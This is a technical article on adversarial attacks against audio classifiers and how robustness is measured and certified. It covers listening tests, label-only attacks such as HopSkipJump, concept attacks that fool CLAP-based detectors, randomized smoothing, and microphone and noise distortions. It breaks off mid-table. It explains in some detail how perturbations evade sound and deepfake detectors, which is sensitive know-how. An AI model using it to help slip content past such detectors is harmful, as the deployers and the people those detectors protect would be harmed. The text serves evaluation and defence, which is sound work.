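Each listener heard clips at only one volume, either quiet, medium or loud. In an ABX test, the listener hears a clean clip and an altered one, then one of the two again, and has to say which it was. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

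| Loudness of the original | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% (35 of 36) | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% (33 of 36) | 78–98% |
| Loud | 55.6% (20 of 36) | 38–72% |

The listeners also rated the naturalness of single clips without a clean version to compare. They judged 86.9% of the quiet altered clips to contain an artificial sound, against 14.7% of the quiet clean ones. But they misidentified only 13 of 216 commands, and 9 of those were clean recordings. The attack would have succeeded at every loudness if the command only had to be understood, but only with loud clips if it had to avoid suspicion.

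The peak measure failed because it treated the clip as a whole. Vadillo and Santana separated the part that holds 95% of a clip's energy from the background, then compared the average levels of the perturbation and the recording in each. In the background, about half of the perturbations were less than 20 dB below the recording. Their web page of listening examples, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, includes a clip that scores -32 dB on the usual measure and -7 dB on theirs. A later version of the experiment with 36 people led to the same conclusion, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021).

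These results are a rough guide to interpreting IBM's table. Vadillo and Santana limited the L2 distance to 0.1. If their samples ranged from -1 to 1, that limit corresponds to about -62 dBFS in a one-second clip, almost the same as IBM's median perturbation. If so, people would probably notice the IBM perturbation in a quiet recording but not in a loud one, although this also depends on what the noise sounds like.

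Other studies differ on whether listeners can hear the changes. *SirenAttack* (2019) recruited 200 native English speakers, who correctly recognised 92.0% of the altered recordings and 93.5% of the originals. However, 38.5% found the altered audio a little noisy and another 10.5% found it noisy. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) ran a stricter test, in which 15 audio and multimedia researchers with good equipment compared 12 pairs of five-second samples. Their average accuracy was not significantly above chance.

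A small listening test can give a result "not significantly above chance" even when listeners can hear the perturbation. With 36 trials, a panel must answer at least 24 correctly for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If listeners' true rate of correct answers were 60%, the panel would still fall short of 24 about three times in four. A tester who wants to call a perturbation inaudible needs several hundred trials and should include quiet recordings.

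### Codecs, resampling and loudspeakers

People sometimes dismiss audio attacks because they expect the path to the classifier to destroy the perturbation. This is often plausible for HopSkipJump, because its finished examples lie so close to the decision boundary. MP3 and similar codecs save space by discarding detail that masking should make inaudible, and a carefully hidden perturbation is made of such detail. Resampling to 8 kHz removes everything above 4,000 Hz. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone add echoes and noise.

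The argument is weaker when the service itself applies the codec. Every query then passes through the same compression, so the labels that guide the attack already reflect its effect. A tester who expects another codec along the way should apply it to the finished adversarial files. Playback in a room makes the attack harder because the sound arrives slightly different each time, and HopSkipJump works poorly with inconsistent labels.

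MixedTruth reports that TruMix passed 3.2% of synthetic recordings as real after MP3 or AAC compression and 4.3% after Opus, slightly fewer than the 4.7% without compression. Compression alone therefore did not disguise synthetic sound, but the codec test does not show whether the HopSkipJump examples would have survived compression.

An attacker can also design a perturbation to survive playback, usually by making it stronger, but people then notice it. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used masking to hide perturbations built to withstand room distortions. Listeners still reported noise in 83% of cases, compared with 6% for clean audio and 100% for robust examples without masking. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people listened to each of six examples aimed at a speech recogniser. For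 five of the six, only one or two people picked out the hidden phrase, even when shown a list of eight phrases. The researchers concluded that the examples sounded like mere noise, which may be good enough for an attack on a noisy street but less so in a quiet office.

### Sounds that survive the street

In November 2026, Torp and colleagues described an attack that avoids this trade-off by giving up the original recording. They compare two ways to attack systems built on public CLAP models without querying them. One adds a small perturbation to an existing recording. The other, which they call a concept attack, uses an audio generator to make a new recording of the same kind of sound, such as a different gunshot, that CLAP misclassifies. The concept attack adds no noise that a listener could notice or a codec could remove.

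The difference is largest on Audio Flamingo 2, a model that answers questions about sound. It belongs to the CLAP family but shares no parameters with the public models that the attackers used. The team tested it on two collections of everyday sounds, ESC-50 with 50 classes and UrbanSound8K with ten:

| Result on Audio Flamingo 2 | Concept attack | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ESC-50: correct answers that became wrong | 69.2% | 18.3% |
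| ESC-50: answers with the attacker's label | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| UrbanSound8K: correct answers that became wrong | 60.9% | 19.1% |
| UrbanSound8K: answers with the attacker's label | 31.1% | 13.1% |

Concept attacks also remained effective after audio processing. On one of the public CLAP models, they produced the attacker's label in 86% of cases on ESC-50 and 79% on UrbanSound8K. After the team resampled the audio to 8 kHz and back, the success rate was still about 74% on both datasets. MP3 compression at bitrates as low as 32 kilobits per second, filtering and added noise reduced it more. Retraining the CLAP model on other audio for 20 rounds lowered the concept attack's success rate only from 86.4% to 82.1%.

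For the physical test, the researchers played the files through a small consumer loudspeaker, once on a noisy street in Hollywood and once inside a car. They re-recorded the sound with a professional microphone and with an iPhone 16 Pro. On the iPhone recordings, Audio Flamingo 2 gave the attacker's label for 18–19% of the concept attacks and for 1.25–11.8% of the perturbations.

Part of that 18–19% is luck, because Audio Flamingo 2 is right on only about 40% of unaltered UrbanSound8K clips. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 7% of clips would get any given wrong label without an attack, and at most 11% if every answer were wrong. On ESC-50 it would be nearer 1%. The concept attack beats these rates on both collections, so it still has some effect despite the street and the cheap microphone, but it is not reliable, at least for forcing one particular label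 on this model.

It's less certain that people would still hear the original kind of sound in the new recordings. The team kept a recording if at least one of two independent audio models detected that sound with 90% confidence. They did not run a listening study, so some "gunshots" that CLAP classifies as hammering may sound like hammering to people too. They also tested only research models, not commercial services.

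This method also works only for some purposes. It suits an attacker who can choose what to upload, or who wants to trigger an alarm with a sound that people would find harmless. It cannot disguise a real gunshot as it happens, or a particular recording that has to reach its audience intact. A HopSkipJump test gives no information about attackers who use this method, however many queries it makes, because HopSkipJump searches only for changes to an existing recording.

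## What an attack result proves and what a certificate proves

Even for small changes to an existing recording, an attack like HopSkipJump can only prove that a classifier is vulnerable. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by submitting the altered file to the classifier. But if the attack finds nothing within an L2 distance of 25, the minimum adversarial distance may still be 24 or even 2.

A norm-bounded claim covers every recording in the norm ball, while a long HopSkipJump run tries perhaps 25,000 recordings. If each of the 160,000 samples in a ten-second clip can stay the same or move one step up or down, the ball contains 3^160,000 recordings, a number with more than 76,000 digits.

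A certificate is a proof that no input within a stated radius changes the classifier's answer. It gives a lower bound on the minimum distance, and an attack gives an upper bound:

certified radius ≤ minimum adversarial distance ≤ distance found by an attack.

The same ordering holds for a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of clips that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius larger than ε, and

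certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The test set of four clips used earlier to explain robust accuracy can show this. The classifier gets one clip wrong anyway, and the other three now also have certified radii:

| Clip | Certified radius | Minimum distance | Distance found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| C | 6 | 40 | 60 |

At ε = 5, certified accuracy is 25%, and both robust accuracy and accuracy under attack are 50%. At ε = 20, certified accuracy is 0%, robust accuracy is 25%, and accuracy under attack is 50%. A tester never sees robust accuracy itself, so at ε = 20 the tester knows only that it lies between 0% and 50%.

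### How loose the upper bound can be

HopSkipJump can find a distance larger than the true minimum if it runs out of queries, if a poor starting sound leads it to a local minimum, or if inconsistent classifier outputs near the boundary cause errors in its binary search. The final distance doesn't show whether any of these happened, so the easiest way to detect an overestimate is to run a different attack.

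Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026), ran HopSkipJump and three other existing label-only attacks on ImageNet photographs, with 30,000 queries per image, and kept the smallest perturbation that any of the four found for each image. These perturbations had an average L2 distance of 2.26. When they added their own attack, DACES, the average fell to 1.44. So the best results from the four attacks had overstated the average minimum distance by more than half, and the true average may be even lower than 1.44.

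DACES draws a set of perturbations from a normal distribution, favours the smallest ones that change the label, and fits the next distribution to them. As long as the smallest perturbation in the set changes the label, DACES queries only that one and treats the larger ones as changing it too. On ImageNet, the better of its two versions also searches a grid of 16 × 16 pixels and enlarges the result, which reduces the number of values to search from 150,528 to 768.

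DACES outperforms HopSkipJump on some networks but not others. Duwe and colleagues scored each attack by adding up the size of its perturbations over the whole run, weighted by the number of queries, so a lower score is better. On seven ImageNet networks, DACES's average score was 21% lower than HopSkipJump's, although HopSkipJump scored lower on two of them. On three of four networks for the small CIFAR-100 photographs, HopSkipJump's score was only a quarter to a third of DACES's. The comparison somewhat favours DACES, because they tuned it automatically but ran the other attacks with their published settings.

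*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain under L-infinity. Its attack moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount and looks for the best pattern of ups and downs. To compare two patterns, an earlier attack of this type used a binary search of about ten queries to find the size at which a pattern changes the label. ADBA instead tries both patterns at one size. If only one changes the label, that one is better, and the attack doesn't need to find the exact sizes. If both do, it tries a smaller size, and if neither does, it tries a larger one. An improved version picks sizes that have about an even chance of separating the two patterns, so a comparison should take two attempts, or four queries, on average. In the experiments it took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

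With at most 10,000 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.05, this version succeeded on 99.5% to 100% of images on six ImageNet classifiers, using 198 to 686 queries on average. HopSkipJump succeeded on only 12.7% to 29.5%.

These HopSkipJump figures are hard to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues got a success rate of 12.7% on a ResNet-50 network. On the same type of network, Chen and colleagues reached a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so well over half of their images must have been within 0.05. The two teams used different images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Wang and colleagues' few successful HopSkipJump runs took a median of only 401 queries, which suggests that the attack made little progress in the remaining 9,600. A setting or a fault in the code may have caused the low success rate.

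A tester can check whether the attack itself is working by first running it on an undefended classifier with inputs of the same size. If the attack needs large perturbations there too, its failure to find small ones on another classifier is weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

Neither team tested audio. ADBA starts by moving all values in the same direction. On a waveform, this adds a constant offset that barely changes the mel spectrogram, so ADBA may need more queries on audio than on images.

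### Defences that hide the gradient

White-box attacks can also fail on a weak classifier, because they follow the gradient, which can be useless even when the decision boundary is close to the input. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes this problem, called gradient masking, as a cause of false claims of security.

The toy classifier from the start can show how it works. It adds up four samples and returns "silence" if the sum s is at least 1,020. Suppose it does this by computing a score for silence,

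1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 1,020))),

and returning "silence" when the score is at least 0.5. The labels are the same as before. For the original recording s is 1,000, so the score is about e^(−200), or 10^(−87), and the gradient is about as small. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent anything that small, so the computer stores zero. A white-box attack then has no direction to follow, even though adding 5 to each sample would still change the label. HopSkipJump has no such difficulty, because it works at the boundary and uses only the labels.

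Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of the first. The second network's scores are so extreme that the gradient almost vanishes. In 2019, Chen and colleagues used HopSkipJump to attack such a network on the MNIST digits, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. The attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000.

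The digit classifier trained on adversarial examples held up much better: HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries. But the basic iterative method (BIM), a white-box attack that takes repeated small steps in the direction of the gradient's signs, succeeded on 7.4%. A tester who ran only BIM would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 3.5 percentage points. Someone with full access to a model can also query it for labels, so if a white-box evaluation succeeds on fewer images than a label-only one, its attacks were too weak.

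Randomness can also hide the gradient, and it can interfere with HopSkipJump. Region-based classification draws random points from a cube around the input, classifies each and returns the majority label. Near the boundary, that label can change between queries on the same input, and Chen and colleagues found that their binary search became unstable. They raised its threshold to 0.01, over 200 times the usual value for L2 on images of this size. With that change and 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 82% of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 and on 93% within an L2 distance of 3. A tester who kept the default threshold might have reported the defence as robust.

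Chen and colleagues recommend HopSkipJump as a "first step" in evaluating a defence. White-box attacks should follow, because they are usually much more efficient. Each HopSkipJump query returns one of two answers, while one gradient computation on a ten-second clip returns 160,000 numbers. On the TruMix detector, the white-box attacks produced valid evasions at more than twice HopSkipJump's rate.

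The tester should combine the results clip by clip, as Duwe and colleagues did. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clips correctly, a white-box attack succeeds on 60 of them, and HopSkipJump succeeds on 35, including 10 that the white-box attack missed. Together the attacks succeed on 70 clips, so accuracy under attack is 30%, rather than the 40% measured with the white-box attack alone.

### How noise and voting produce a certificate

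A majority vote like the one in region-based classification can have a proof of robustness if the noise has the right distribution. This method is called randomized smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019.

Take a recording x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample. Classify the result with an ordinary network, the base classifier, and repeat this thousands of times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the label that wins the vote. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. As Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, restate the theorem, no perturbation with an L2 distance below

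R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof considers the worst that a perturbation δ of length r could do. Adding δ to the recording shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. This changes the probability density at each possible recording by the factor

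e^((rz − r²/2)/σ²),

where z is how far that recording lies from x in the direction of δ. The factor is smallest where z is lowest. The winning label therefore loses the most votes if it covers exactly the recordings with z below some limit. (This step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.)

In the direction of δ, the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The limit that gives the winning label a probability of p_A is thus σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). After the shift, the recordings below this limit have a probability of

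Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

The runner-up gains the most if it covers the recordings with the highest z, and its probability then rises to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).

The winning label stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ. Solving for r gives R.

The argument makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so the certificate holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented. But the base classifier must handle noisy inputs well, or no label will have a clear lead. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) calls this the main requirement, and its speaker recognition network needed extra training to meet it.

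Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so the tester counts votes and uses a lower confidence bound. Each certificate therefore has a chance of being wrong, typically at most 0.1%.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds by following the range of possible values through every layer of a network. It works only with some network designs, and it requires too much computation for complex networks and inputs with many dimensions.

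### Why audio certificates are so small

Suppose a base classifier gives 99% of noisy copies of a ten-second clip the same label when the noise is at −40 dBFS. On a scale from −1 to 1, this noise has σ = 0.01. If the runner-up gets the other 1%, then

R = (0.01/2) · (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.0233.

With √d = 400, this is an RMS change of 0.000058 per sample, which is about −85 dBFS, or about two steps of the 16-bit scale. The classifier tolerates noise at −40 dBFS, but the certificate covers only perturbations at least some 45 dB quieter.

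The gap arises because random noise spreads its energy over all dimensions. The noise has a total L2 length of about σ√d, which is 4 here, but it typically moves the recording by only σ, or 0.01, in any one direction. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into the direction that leads across the decision boundary. A classifier that tolerates random noise of length 4 is therefore guaranteed to resist only perturbations a few times σ long.

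The ratio between the two lengths is √d / Φ⁻¹(p_A). In decibels, the gap is

10 · log₁₀(d) − 20 · log₁₀(Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

For p_A = 0.99 and noise at −40 dBFS, it grows with the length of the clip as follows:

| Clip at 16 kHz | d | Certified L2 radius | Certified RMS level (dBFS) | Gap (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 16,000 | 0.0233 | −74.7 | 34.7 |
| 10 seconds | 160,000 | 0.0233 | −84.7 | 44.7 |
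| 1 minute | 960,000 | 0.0233 | −92.5 | 52.5 |

A better proof could not close this gap using the vote alone. A classifier with a flat boundary at a distance of 0.0233 would keep its label on 99% of the noisy copies, but a perturbation just over 0.0233 long, straight across the boundary, would change the label. The vote does not rule out that the real classifier behaves this way, so a vendor who shows that a classifier works in loud hiss has shown very little about deliberate attacks.

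0.0233 corresponds to an L2 distance of 762 in 16-bit steps. IBM's table gives a 5th percentile of 887.0 and a median of 11,538.6, which are comparable if the table uses the same units. IBM's classifier has no smoothing, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how far apart the two kinds of bound can be.

### Certified audio models in decibels

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified classifiers for one-second spoken commands and five-second everyday sounds. They trained the networks with added noise and used 10,000 votes per clip. The table gives the certified radius as an SNR, so lower values mean stronger certificates:

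| Recordings | Noise σ | Correct, with any certificate | Median L2 radius | Median certified SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.0080 | 83.98 |
| Spoken commands | 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.0640 | 65.92 |
| Everyday sounds | 0.0025 | 68.70% | 0.0080 | 90.97 |
| Everyday sounds | 0.02 | 65.53% | 0.0640 | 72.91 |

The accuracy column counts any radius above zero, so it does not mean that 92.10% of the commands were safe at 65.92 dB.

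At the same σ, both collections have the same median radius, but the certificate is 7 dB weaker in SNR for the everyday sounds. The team adjusted all recordings to the same RMS level, so the difference comes entirely from the everyday sounds being five times as long.

For a recording at −20 dBFS, a certified SNR of 65.92 dB allows an RMS change of about 1.7 steps of the 16-bit scale, and 72.91 dB allows 0.7 of a step. At the lower noise setting, the limits are 0.2 and 0.1 of a step. At that setting, saving the recording as a 16-bit file would take it outside the certified radius, because rounding decimal samples to whole steps causes an RMS change of about 0.29 of a step. The label would almost certainly stay the same, but the certificate would no longer guarantee it.

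The radii are small partly because of the number of votes. In every row the median radius is 3.2σ, the most that 10,000 votes can certify. Even if all of them agree, the tester can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.9993, and Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is 3.2. Certifying 4σ would take about 220,000 unanimous votes and increase the radius by only 1.9 dB. Adding more noise increases the radius faster. On spoken commands, accuracy barely fell as σ rose to 0.02, so a higher σ might have worked there too.

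Korzh and colleagues (2025) certified speaker identification, in which a network turns a voice into a list of numbers and picks the closest of 1,118 enrolled speakers. With three-second clips and σ = 0.01, their graphs of certified accuracy extend to L2 radii of about 0.005. If the samples run from −1 to 1, a change of that size has an RMS level of −93 dBFS, or three-quarters of a 16-bit step. Their method also works for speakers who enrol after training, but ordinary voting over a fixed list of speakers gave larger radii.

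They also attacked the same models and found them much more robust than the certificates guaranteed, but they caution that stronger attacks might narrow this gap. The true minimum distance is between the certified distance and the distance the attack found, and for audio this range is still very wide.

Certification takes a lot of computation. Korzh and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies, which took about 30 seconds with one network and 120 seconds with another. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), Olivier and Raj found that tens of thousands of runs per sentence were infeasible for a large speech recogniser on a single graphics card, but the runs are independent, so they can be split across several cards.

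A certificate also depends on where in the pipeline the tester adds the noise. At σ = 0.02, Park and colleagues certified 68.42% of the everyday sounds when they added the noise to the mel spectrogram and 65.53% when they added it to the waveform. The higher figure covers changes to the spectrogram, not to the sound, so it does not mean the classifier is more robust.

When the team clipped the waveforms to the range from −1 to 1 after adding noise, certified accuracy on spoken commands fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. Their figures imply that the recordings had an RMS of about 1, so the clipping cut off much of the speech itself. The certificate is still valid, but it applies to the classifier together with the clipping step, so a vendor who runs the classifier without that step can't rely on it.

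### What even a perfect certificate leaves open

A deployer should first check that the product uses the smoothed classifier's vote. The certificate applies only to that classifier, so a vendor who certifies it but ships the faster base network can't offer the guarantee.

Even with the vote in place, the certified label may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is correct. A classifier that labels every sound "dog bark" would receive a certificate for every recording. An attacker can also submit a recording that is already altered, and the classifier may certify the false label. This is not a problem on a test set, because the tester knows the right labels and counts only correct answers. In use, nobody supplies the right label, so a large radius is not evidence that the recording is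 unaltered.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security, because buyers hear "guaranteed" and neglect other protections. They also warn that an attacker who can see the radii learns where not to search. They accept in principle that partial protection is better than none, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. For audio, the small size of the radii is a stronger reason for doubt. They cover only changes smaller than a single step of the 16-bit scale, and few attackers need to stay within that limit. A vendor who stated the radii in decibels would therefore have trouble overselling them.

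An L2 certificate is even weaker under L-infinity. The largest L-infinity ball that fits inside an L2 ball of radius R has radius R/√d. In the ten-second example this radius is 1.9 steps, so in a 16-bit file the certificate covers a change of only one step per sample if every sample can change. Korzh and colleagues note that an L-infinity certificate that does not shrink with the length of the recording seems unattainable. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses*, smoothing worked well against the L-infinity attacks tested, but this does not prove that it would withstand others.

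Korzh and colleagues stress that a certificate for one recording of a speaker does not protect a new recording of the same person, and that current methods do not help against deepfakes. A cloned voice is a new recording, and the system may identify it as the victim's voice and certify that identification with a large radius.

A certificate also doesn't cover harmless changes that have a large L2 norm. The inaudible one-sample delay described earlier has an SNR of about 8 dB, while the strongest median certificate in Park and colleagues' experiments covers only changes with an SNR of 66 dB or higher.

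## Ordinary sound changes and reliability in the field

A one-sample delay is one of many ordinary changes that can affect a sound before it reaches a classifier. Others include a higher volume, a cheaper microphone or a sensor moved closer to a wall. A deployer needs the classifier to keep its label through all of these changes, and a norm-bounded result is little evidence that it will.

### Recordings that sound alike but are far apart

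Take a ten-second clip at 16 kHz with an RMS level of −20 dBFS. Its RMS is 3,276.8 steps of the 16-bit scale, so its L2 norm is

‖x‖₂ = 400 × 3,276.8 = 1,310,720 steps.

Turning the volume up by 1 dB multiplies every sample by 10^(1/20), or 1.122. The perturbation is therefore 0.122 times the recording, an L2 distance of about 160,000 steps. That is 14 times the median distance in IBM's table, if the table uses 16-bit steps. Most people would barely notice the change in volume. A change of 0.08 dB, which nobody would hear, also exceeds IBM's median.

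Inverting the polarity multiplies every sample by −1, as happens when someone swaps the two wires of a loudspeaker. The perturbation is −2x, which has twice the norm of the original signal x, yet people normally hear no difference. A classifier that starts from a spectrogram of energies also gives the same answer, because x and −x have the same energy at every frequency. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, explain that very different waveforms can produce the same spectrum. A network that takes the raw waveform as input may classify x and −x differently.

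For a time shift, the distance depends on how closely the recording resembles its own delayed copy. If ρ is the correlation between the two, then, ignoring the ends of the clip,

distance = ‖x‖₂ · √(2(1 − ρ)).

For a 1,000 Hz tone, a delay of one sample gives ρ = 0.92. A delay of eight samples gives ρ = −1, the same as inverting the polarity. Eight samples last half a millisecond, in which sound travels 17 cm, so moving the microphone that distance can cause the same delay. For a steady hiss, ρ is close to zero after a delay of one sample.

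| Change to the clip | L2 distance (steps) | Multiple of IBM's median | SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume up by 1 dB | 160,000 | 14 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 Hz tone delayed by one sample | 511,000 | 44 | 8.2 |
| Hiss delayed by one sample | 1,854,000 | 161 | −3.0 |
| Polarity inverted | 2,621,000 | 227 | −6.0 |

Making the norm ball larger does not solve the problem, because a ball large enough to include the inverted recording would also include silence, which is only half as far from the original, at 1,310,720 steps. A classifier that kept its label throughout that ball would give a dog bark and silence the same label.

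Moving the waveform a small distance can also change the correct label. Suppose the clip contains a distant gunshot that lasts a tenth of a second, with an RMS of 300 steps (−41 dBFS). The gunshot covers 1,600 samples, so erasing it moves the waveform by 300 × √1,600 = 12,000 steps, close to IBM's median. A classifier that still returned "gunshot" would then be wrong.

A tester can avoid these problems by applying each ordinary change directly and counting how often the classifier's answer changes. audEERING's *Method Tests* describes such checks for models that estimate emotion from speech. The company changes the volume by 1 or 2 dB, cuts 100 to 1,000 samples from the start, or adds white noise at an SNR of 35 to 45 dB, and requires at least 95% of predictions to stay the same. It tuned the settings by ear on an example so that each change sounded subtle. Changes that are subtle to the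 ear can differ greatly in size. On the clip above, raising the volume by 2 dB moves the waveform by 339,000 steps, 26 times as far as the 13,000 steps from adding noise at an SNR of 40 dB.

### Searching for a harmful filter

Every microphone and room strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Dettmer and colleagues (ICASSP 2026) searched for filters with this effect that make a classifier fail.

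The filter h is a list of gains, one for each mel band, that stay constant over time. A gain of 1 leaves the band unchanged. A volume change is the special case in which all the gains are equal.

The attack adapts projected gradient descent. It starts with every gain at 1 and computes how the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, responds to each cell of the spectrogram. It then adds up these gradients over time and moves each band's gain by a fixed amount α in the direction that should increase the loss:

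hᵢ ← clip(hᵢ + α · sign(Σⱼ gᵢⱼ)).

Here gᵢⱼ is the gradient at band i and time frame j, and "clip" keeps the gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The search ends when the classifier makes a mistake or the attack reaches its step limit. The attacker controls only 128 numbers on one network and 64 on the other, far fewer than in an attack that changes every audio sample.

Dettmer and colleagues trained five copies each of the transformer PaSST and the convolutional network CNN14 on three collections: the everyday sounds of ESC-50, the 35 spoken words of SpeechCommands, and the 305,979 musical instrument notes of NSynth. The training included random volume changes and other common variations, but accuracy still fell considerably on all three collections, even at small values of ε.

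To check that the gradients helped, the team also drew filters at random from the same range. The attack did significantly more damage than random search in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, the exception being CNN14 on NSynth. In ordinary use, people don't choose microphones to maximize errors, so accuracy under the worst filter is a pessimistic guide to accuracy with a new device.

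The figures are probably too optimistic as worst-case estimates, though. At ε = 1, the attack could set every gain to zero and erase the sound, but neither method found this filter reliably. The update rule may be partly responsible. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a gain is Σⱼ xᵢⱼgᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is the value of the original spectrogram. The published formula leaves out xᵢⱼ, and an attack that included it might find more harmful filters.

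The team then trained PaSST on the filters that most reduced its accuracy, using ten values of ε from 0.1 to 1. This made it much more accurate under the filter attack on all three collections, even when the training ε was small. The protection weakened when the attack exceeded the training ε. Accuracy on unfiltered recordings fell slightly, and training took up to ten times as long on the two larger collections. ESC-50 remained the easiest to attack, possibly because it had only 1,200 training recordings. The test used the same attack as the training, so the gain on real microphones is unknown.

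The study still uses an L-infinity ball, but places it around the filter instead of the recording. If the gains apply to amplitude, ε = 0.1 lets each band rise or fall by a little under 1 dB. On the example clip, such a filter can move the waveform by up to 131,000 steps, 11 times IBM's median. But the ball doesn't include a faint click in a silent passage, because a filter can only change sound that is already there. So robustness within one of these balls doesn't guarantee robustness within the other.

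### Changing the microphone

A real microphone's gain usually varies smoothly with frequency, but the attack sets each band's gain separately. Dettmer and colleagues suggest limiting the search to filters that model real devices.

Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, tested the filters of 20 real smartphones without adversarial search. In an echo-free room, they measured how each phone's microphone responds to sound, then applied those responses to clinical speech recordings. Two networks then classified each speaker as having a voice disorder or not.

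On the original recordings, the networks scored 84.01% and 84.22%, averaged over healthy and disordered voices. The phones reduced these scores by an average of only 2.68 and 2.53 percentage points, but they changed 10% of the first network's labels and 7% of the second's. The scores fell by less because some changes corrected earlier mistakes. The changed labels matter more to patients, because a patient's diagnosis could depend on the choice of phone.

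The Moto G9 caused a much larger drop than the average phone. It lowered the first network's score by 12.53 points, to 71.48%, probably because its microphone strongly weakens frequencies between 500 and 2,000 Hz. A deployer therefore has to test the device that people will actually use. Training for microphone changes recovered about 7 of these points, even when the training phones did not include the Moto G9.

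Simulated phones leave out background noise and the speaker's distance from the microphone. audEERING's *Robustness recording condition* uses speech that several microphones recorded at the same time. Four models estimate arousal (how agitated or calm a voice sounds) on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction counts as unchanged if it moves by less than 0.05, and a model passes if at least 80% of its predictions are unchanged.

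| Model | Unchanged, headset to boundary microphone | Unchanged, headset to mobile phone |
|---|---|---|
| CNN14 | 43% | 28% |
| w2v2-b | 73% | 58% |
| hubert-b | 79% | 76% |
| axlstm | 51% | 44% |

A boundary microphone lies flat on a surface such as a table. All four models failed both tests. The 0.05 limit is strict, and many of these changes would not matter to someone who only wants to separate calm callers from angry ones. The differences between models are more informative. CNN14 changed its estimate for almost three-quarters of the phone recordings, while hubert-b did so for about a quarter.

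Unstable predictions do not always mean lower accuracy. audEERING's *Robustness spectral tilt* describes tests with filters that gradually strengthen the low or the high frequencies. CNN14 failed six of eight tests, including all four that measure how many predictions stay the same. But with low frequencies strengthened, the model's agreement with human ratings fell by at most 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With high frequencies strengthened, agreement rose by 0.10 on one collection and fell by 0.12 on another. Those two changes average −0.01, which makes the effect look much smaller than it was on either collection. *Testing correctness, fairness, and robustness of speech emotion recognition* (2025), the paper behind these tests, warns that models with the same overall score can behave very differently.

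Background noise can do more harm than a new microphone. audEERING cites a study by Jaiswal and Provost in which sounds such as rain and coughing, at an SNR of 20 dB, cut the performance of emotion models by about 50%. On the example clip, noise at 20 dB is an L2 distance of 131,000 steps. A 1 dB volume change is a larger distance, 160,000 steps, but few people would expect it to halve a model's performance. Results are hard to compare without a standard procedure, so *Robuser* (2024), a benchmark for speech emotion models, applies various kinds of noise and distortion to any speech collection.

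### Does norm-ball robustness predict reliability?

Although distance is a poor measure of harm, a classifier that withstands small worst-case changes might still handle ordinary ones better. The best audio evidence for this comes from birdsong. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings people made by pointing a microphone at one bird, then tested them on recordings from fixed outdoor microphones, where several species call at once over wind and other noise. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the recordings used to develop a model and those it processes in use.

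The team compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training, in which the network also learns from perturbed spectrograms. The perturbations were chosen to increase the classification error in one kind and to disrupt the network's internal representation of the sound in the other. Both kept the perturbations within an L-infinity ball around the spectrogram, with ε = 0.1 in standardised units.

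The robustness score below measures how well performance holds up under a white-box attack at ε = 0.01. A score of 1 means no loss. The last column gives the mean average precision on seven collections of unaltered field recordings.

| Network | Perturbations in training | Robustness score | Precision in the field |
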